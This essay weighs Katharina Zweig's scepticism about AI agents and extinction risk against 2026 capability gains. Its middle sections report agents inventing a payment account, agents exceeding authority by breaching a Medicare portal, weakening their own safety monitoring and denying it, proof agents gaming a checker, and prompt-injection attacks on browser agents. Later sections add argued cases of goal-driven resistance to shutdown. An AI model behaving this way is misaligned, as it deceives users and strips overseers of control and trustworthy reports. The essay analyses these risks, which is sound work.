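In a hypothetical booking with 20 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, completes the booking correctly in 0.99²⁰ of cases, or about 82 percent. With 99.9 percent accuracy per step, it succeeds in about 98 percent. At that rate, if the agent pays with a prepaid card holding 300 euros and each failure loses the whole amount, the average loss is about 6 euros per trip. Many people would accept that, but the card doesn't limit other kinds of damage,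 such as a missed funeral or an email to the wrong person.

Many people already use AI agents, although the argument over whether to trust them continues. According to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Deutschland bei KI-Agenten weltweit in der Spitzengruppe* (2026), almost half of employees in Germany use them at work. t3n's *Tokenisiert euch* (2026) describes shopping by agent as increasingly part of everyday life, and Mastercard says it is helping to create standards for payments that agents make. This adoption doesn't show that agents are safe. VDI nachrichten's *KI-Agenten im Solobetrieb* (2026) warns that agents can be a valuable help to people who run a business alone, but that unsupervised agents can ruin them.

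### What the newer models can do

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid most points have four such neighbours, which makes about 2n pairs. Cleverer arrangements give slightly more pairs, and Erdős conjectured that none gives far more. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. No solution was known before, so the model can't have been repeating one. *Kooperieren mit KI-Agenten* (Koch, 2026) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying that we constantly have to raise our estimate of what language models can do in mathematics.

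Software has changed just as quickly. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Models have since improved further. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the two models roughly level at the top of its index of many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record.

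This work makes it hard to maintain that language models can't think about a task in any sense that matters for getting it done. Someone who means thinking in the full human sense can still say that they can't, but then it is unclear why an agent would need that kind of thinking to book a flight. These successes don't show that people can leave such systems unsupervised, since nine mathematicians went through the proof and an engineer supervised the translation.

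### What goes wrong when agents act

In 2025 Anthropic tested a less supervised agent in Project Vend, letting Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, and it lost money. Customers talked it into discounts. It sold metal cubes at a loss and told some customers to pay into an account it had made up. Later that year Anthropic switched to newer models, gave them better tools and made them follow fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. After that the shop rarely had a loss-making week. Zweig could argue that a shopkeeper who understood the customers would have refused the discounts. Her critics could reply that the procedures helped even though no one had settled what the agent understood.

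Dishonest strangers are a bigger problem than generous discounts. An agent reads websites and emails while it works, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. In August 2025 Anthropic tested an agent that operates a web browser on 123 cases of this kind. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time, and 11.2 percent with additional safeguards. By November 2025, attacks on a newer model succeeded about 1 percent of the time in a different test, which Anthropic still called a meaningful risk. The prepaid-card calculation doesn't work here because it treats failures as accidents, while an attacker who finds a trick that works will use it repeatedly.

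Agents have also exceeded their authority without any attacker involved. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News reported on two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

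We can't calculate an error rate from these nineteen cases without knowing how many tasks went well, but the cases do show that a skilled agent can be untrustworthy. These agents failed because they went beyond what the people in charge would have allowed, not because the tasks were too hard. This is close to what Zweig means when she says that an agent must understand its user. But better understanding might not have been enough, since a con man understands his victims very well. An agent also has to stay within its authority, which her argument leaves out.

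Her advice is therefore sound for an unsupervised agent with an ordinary credit card, but "never" is too strong for one that has a small prepaid budget and must ask before each purchase. Similarly, the hosts of a podcast by the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, could imagine handing over their own preliminary research, as long as trained journalists look at it afterwards.

### Work that people can check

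Zweig's 2023 book offers a better guide to when to trust a machine than the credit card rule. She separates decisions people can check from those they can't, and argues that the harder it is to spot a wrong decision, the more important it is to understand how the machine reached it. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how anyone found it, but if a firm rejects an applicant, nobody will find out how well that person would have done the job.

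The most striking results of 2026 are in tasks whose results can be checked. One reason is that developers can train a model on such tasks automatically, by rewarding it whenever a proof checker accepts its proof or its program passes the tests. There is no such test for a fair grade or a good hire. But part of the pattern may come from how progress is measured. It would be difficult to prove that models had become much better at judging job applicants, so we should expect the best-documented gains to be in checkable work even if progress were the same everywhere.

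A check also has to be reliable. Stockhausen (2026) reports in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the AI news page of ingenieur.de, on 100 agents that were supposed to prove mathematical statements for Google DeepMind. One found a gap in the checking system, and 27 minutes later the agents had completed all the open tasks by cheating. Other agents exposed the fraud but couldn't stop it.

Booking a trip falls somewhere in between. The traveller can check the dates and the price in a minute, but would need much longer to find out whether there was a better flight. The timing of the check also matters, because a payment may be hard to get back, whereas a mistake in a proof does no harm before someone checks it. This is a good reason to have the agent prepare the booking and let the traveller confirm it.

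Zweig is not known to have withdrawn her list of failures or her advice about credit cards in light of the newer models. In the SAATKORN notes from 2026 she is as sceptical as before, although the German version includes the concession that AI can support processes as long as humans keep the responsibility. Those notes are about hiring, and a disproved conjecture or a translated program is little evidence of whether she is right about that.

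## Strong AI and human extinction: her view and the case against it

Zweig warns people against giving AI agents their credit cards, but she doesn't seem to fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Her clearest dated remark comes from a public talk in Heilbronn in mid-November 2025. According to TUM Campus Heilbronn's *Humans Still Call the Shots*, she countered the fear that AI will "kill us humans or take away our jobs" by arguing that machines have no intelligence comparable to a human's and can't adapt when a situation changes.

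### From the 2019 book to the Heilbronn talk

The chapter on strong AI in Zweig's 2019 book takes up 14 of about 280 pages and has the offhand title "Die Sache mit der starken KI", roughly "This Business of Strong AI". She also proposes in the book that how closely society supervises software that judges people should depend mainly on how much harm the software can do and how well people can defend themselves against it. By this standard, a superintelligence would need the strictest supervision, since the harm could be total and nobody might be able to resist. But the standard does not account for how likely anyone is to build one.

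In her interview with Deutsche Bank, Zweig called AI "nothing more than a tool". The biggest danger she saw at the time was that people could imitate someone's voice and face to make it seem that the person had said things they hadn't.

Zweig deals with superintelligence more directly in her 2025 book. She reports Sam Altman's view that AI could become superintelligent within a few years, solve the climate problem, build a colony on Mars and discover all the laws of physics. She then lists people who warn about strong AI, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were the first to sign. Zweig presents the letter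 fairly, including its explanation that the aim is to halt only the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general.

She replies that people called language models too dangerous to release long before GPT-4. She probably means GPT-2, which OpenAI held back for some months in 2019 and which turned out fairly harmless. She writes that people have thought AI dangerous for decades, and that this has more to do with us than with the systems.

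To explain this, she looks back at the early history of AI, but she mostly describes overconfidence rather than fear. In the 1950s, the researchers who coined the term "artificial intelligence" expected a well-chosen group to make significant progress in a single summer. By the 1980s, translation programs had 50,000 to 80,000 rules, and when a sentence came out wrong, it was hard to tell which rule to change. This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year for superintelligence, including Altman, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would pose no danger if somebody built one.

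One of Zweig's stories also supports the case against her view. A mother forbids sweets before lunch, then finds her child with chocolate all over its mouth. The child explains that chocolate isn't a sweet. The mother amends the rule, and the child finds another gap. Zweig uses the story to show that nobody can describe the world to a computer in fixed rules. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has long made much the same point about goals. We can't write down everything we care about, so a machine that pursues the goal we did write down may harm the things we left out. A mother can still take the chocolate away from her child, but it would be harder to stop a machine that was much cleverer than we are.

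### Does a dangerous machine need a mind?

Zweig doesn't say whether she shares the assumption that strong AI would need consciousness. If that assumption is right, anyone who doubts that machines could become conscious also has a reason to doubt the danger. The journalist Eva Wolfangel expresses a related doubt in an interview for the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. She doesn't find a superintelligence that exterminates us very realistic, because she can't see where it would get a motivation of its own.

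Russell answers that the task itself supplies the motivation. In his best-known example, somebody tells a robot to fetch the coffee. The robot doesn't have to enjoy life or fear death to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off.

The general argument starts with a machine that picks whatever actions best achieve its goal. For almost any goal, it helps to keep running, to have more money and computing power, and to stop people from changing the goal. If the goal omits something people need, they will want to intervene, and the machine then has a reason to prevent them. If it is also better at planning than they are, it will probably succeed. In Bostrom's version, the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine ends up using everything within reach as material, including people. Stoppel (2026), in *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?*,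 gives German readers a thought experiment of this kind under the heading "Fate as a paperclip". Heil, in an interview with the science-fiction author Karl von Wendt, extends the danger to an AI that doesn't kill everyone but severely and lastingly limits what humanity can become.

This argument doesn't assume that AI has feelings, and Zweig's own examples show why it doesn't need to. Chess computers beat world champions without wanting to win in any human sense, and a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg without malice. Zweig's opposition to autonomous weapons doesn't depend on thinking they are conscious either. In Heilbronn she said of the machine that "there's no entity behind it", meaning that a person has to take responsibility for what it does. That is a good point, but it offers little reassurance about the danger, since a lorry rolling downhill is dangerous even with no driver.

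Her claim that machines can't adapt is a better argument, because a system that can't cope with surprises won't outwit anyone for long. She told the Heilbronn audience about a complaints bot whose developers had apparently never considered European customers. It asked for her phone number and expected an American one. When she explained that European numbers are different, it asked for just the last ten digits.

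But we can learn little about the best systems from a bad complaints bot, and those systems have changed a great deal. In December 2023, shortly after OpenAI had dismissed and rehired Altman, the Science Media Center (2023), which organises briefings for German journalists, invited four experts to discuss superintelligence and how to keep AI in line with human aims. In August 2025, a week after the release of GPT-5, the Science Media Center (2025) held a briefing on the narrower question of whether language models are a path to general AI. Nine months later, a model disproved the Erdős conjecture about unit distances. Mathematics is a long way from running a country or a war, so whether language models can lead to general AI is still an open question. But the belief that machines can't handle new problems is no longer a good reason to feel safe.

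Sarah Spiekermann, who thinks that language models only associate, told Profil in August 2025 that none of the "gurus" had explained what in their data pointed to an approaching superintelligence. She might be less sceptical if one of them had. Spiekermann's position is stronger than Zweig's remark about human nature because she names something that could change her mind. Zweig may be right about why people are afraid and still be wrong about the danger, since people can fear a real danger for bad reasons.

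The argument from goals has weak points too. Developers train today's models to follow many different instructions, not to maximise one quantity, and it's unclear how closely they will come to resemble the machine in the story. To carry out even a brilliant plan, a machine would also need factories, money and people willing to help. Nobody can calculate the probability of human extinction. In December 2024 Hinton put it at 10 to 20 percent within thirty years, based on his own judgement.

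People who take the risk seriously often reply that even a small chance matters. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But the same calculation would make any invented catastrophe look urgent, so the argument depends largely on whether there are good reasons for the 1 percent estimate.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals nobody had given them, such as preserving themselves. They warn of a possibly irreversible loss of human control. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring are a milder case from outside the laboratory. These cases show that machines not generally agreed to be conscious can work against their supervisors. Engineers could still correct the OpenAI agents, and whether such behavior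 would grow into something nobody could correct remains a guess.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other harms?

Many critics make a different objection, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already causes. This objection doesn't depend on what machines can do. Zweig has spent much of her career on such harm, but she is not known to have called existential risk a distraction in any dated statement. Her remark about human nature is a separate claim, about where the fear comes from rather than how it affects politics.

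Others in Germany made the argument loudly in the autumn of 2026. An employee's departure from Anthropic had revived the debate in September, and according to Stoppel some insiders considered extinction within a few years a real risk. Schmollack (2026) replied in the newspaper taz that the warnings were probably more of a marketing strategy than a sign of real danger (*Panikmache der KI-Firmen*). Sander (2026) called the claim ridiculous and the actual threat much more immediate (*Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst*). Regional papers gave the warnings more space. Schwarzwälder Bote's *Düstere Warnungen* featured an expert who fears that humans could get in the way of an AI's goals, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Untergangsszenarien* (2026) presented both thinkers who warn of a loss of control and others who consider it science fiction. Zweig is not known to have commented on this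 round of warnings.

*KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger* (Bergt, 2026) summarizes the AI researcher's version of the charge, which is that the heads of technology companies want to shift responsibility when they tell stories about the end of humanity. Züger says that the main problem is irresponsibility, and she wants AI that serves the common good.

There is a good case for this. If software rejects a job applicant, she can ask which company sold it, who tested it and who decided to use it, but nobody can ask this about a machine that doesn't exist yet. When company heads talk about AI as a force that might turn on us, it is easy to forget that they decide to build it. Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction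 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies went on building more powerful models.

Politicians also have limited time. The British government held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and focused it on the most advanced models. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained in an open letter that people already affected by AI had hardly any say. A summit has a limited number of seats, so in this case the competition for attention was real.

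But we can't judge whether the warning is true from the motives of company heads, and many of the people who give it don't run AI companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. The letter of March 2023 called on governments to step in if the companies wouldn't pause by themselves, which would make little sense if the companies were trying to avoid responsibility. It also raised propaganda and job losses alongside the loss of control.

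The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the distraction argument in a paper published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about harms it causes now, such as discrimination, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers. If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the catastrophic headlines should have worried less about present harms.

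The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more in every case. So the simplest version of the argument, that the public has a fixed amount of worry, looks wrong.

The experiments can't settle the claim that matters most to critics like Züger, that warnings about extinction draw political attention and money away from AI's present harms. Seeing a few headlines in a survey isn't the same as following years of news coverage. More importantly, a participant can worry about two things at once, but a ministry that hires ten people to test advanced models can't use the same money to hire ten inspectors of hiring software. To find out whether the warnings of 2023 had this effect, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and hours of parliamentary debate before and after them, and allow for other changes in those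 years, above all the arrival of ChatGPT.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 shows that lawmakers can at least try to address both current harms and large-scale risks. It sets strict rules for software that screens job applicants and requires the makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Nobody knows whether the hiring rules would have been different if extinction had not been part of the debate.

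Some critics ask different questions. *Wie gefährlich ist KI wirklich?* (Bergt, 2026) is an interview with Judith Simon, a professor of ethics in information technology, about how dangerous AI is and how it could become safer. The headline quotes her as saying that what people want isn't what is good for them. That worry applies to a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager, and it would also apply to a superintelligence that did exactly what people asked.

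### Has she changed her mind?

Zweig is not known to have withdrawn or softened her view of extinction between 2019 and 2026. She called AI a mere tool in the years after her first book, traced the fear of it to human nature in September 2025 and rejected the fear outright that November. In the SAATKORN podcast, online by April 2026, she said that the machine has no intelligence. She was addressing different questions each time, though, so a small change in her view could easily go unnoticed. She has never claimed that AI will stay harmless. In Heilbronn she told her audience that AI would change their lives and those of their grandchildren "for better or for worse".

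Zweig's view of extinction has changed less than the machines she warns about, and her advice on agents is now surprisingly close to Bengio's. He and his colleagues propose building AI that explains the world without acting in it. Zweig doesn't want agents to act because she thinks they understand too little, while Bengio fears how much they may soon be able to do.
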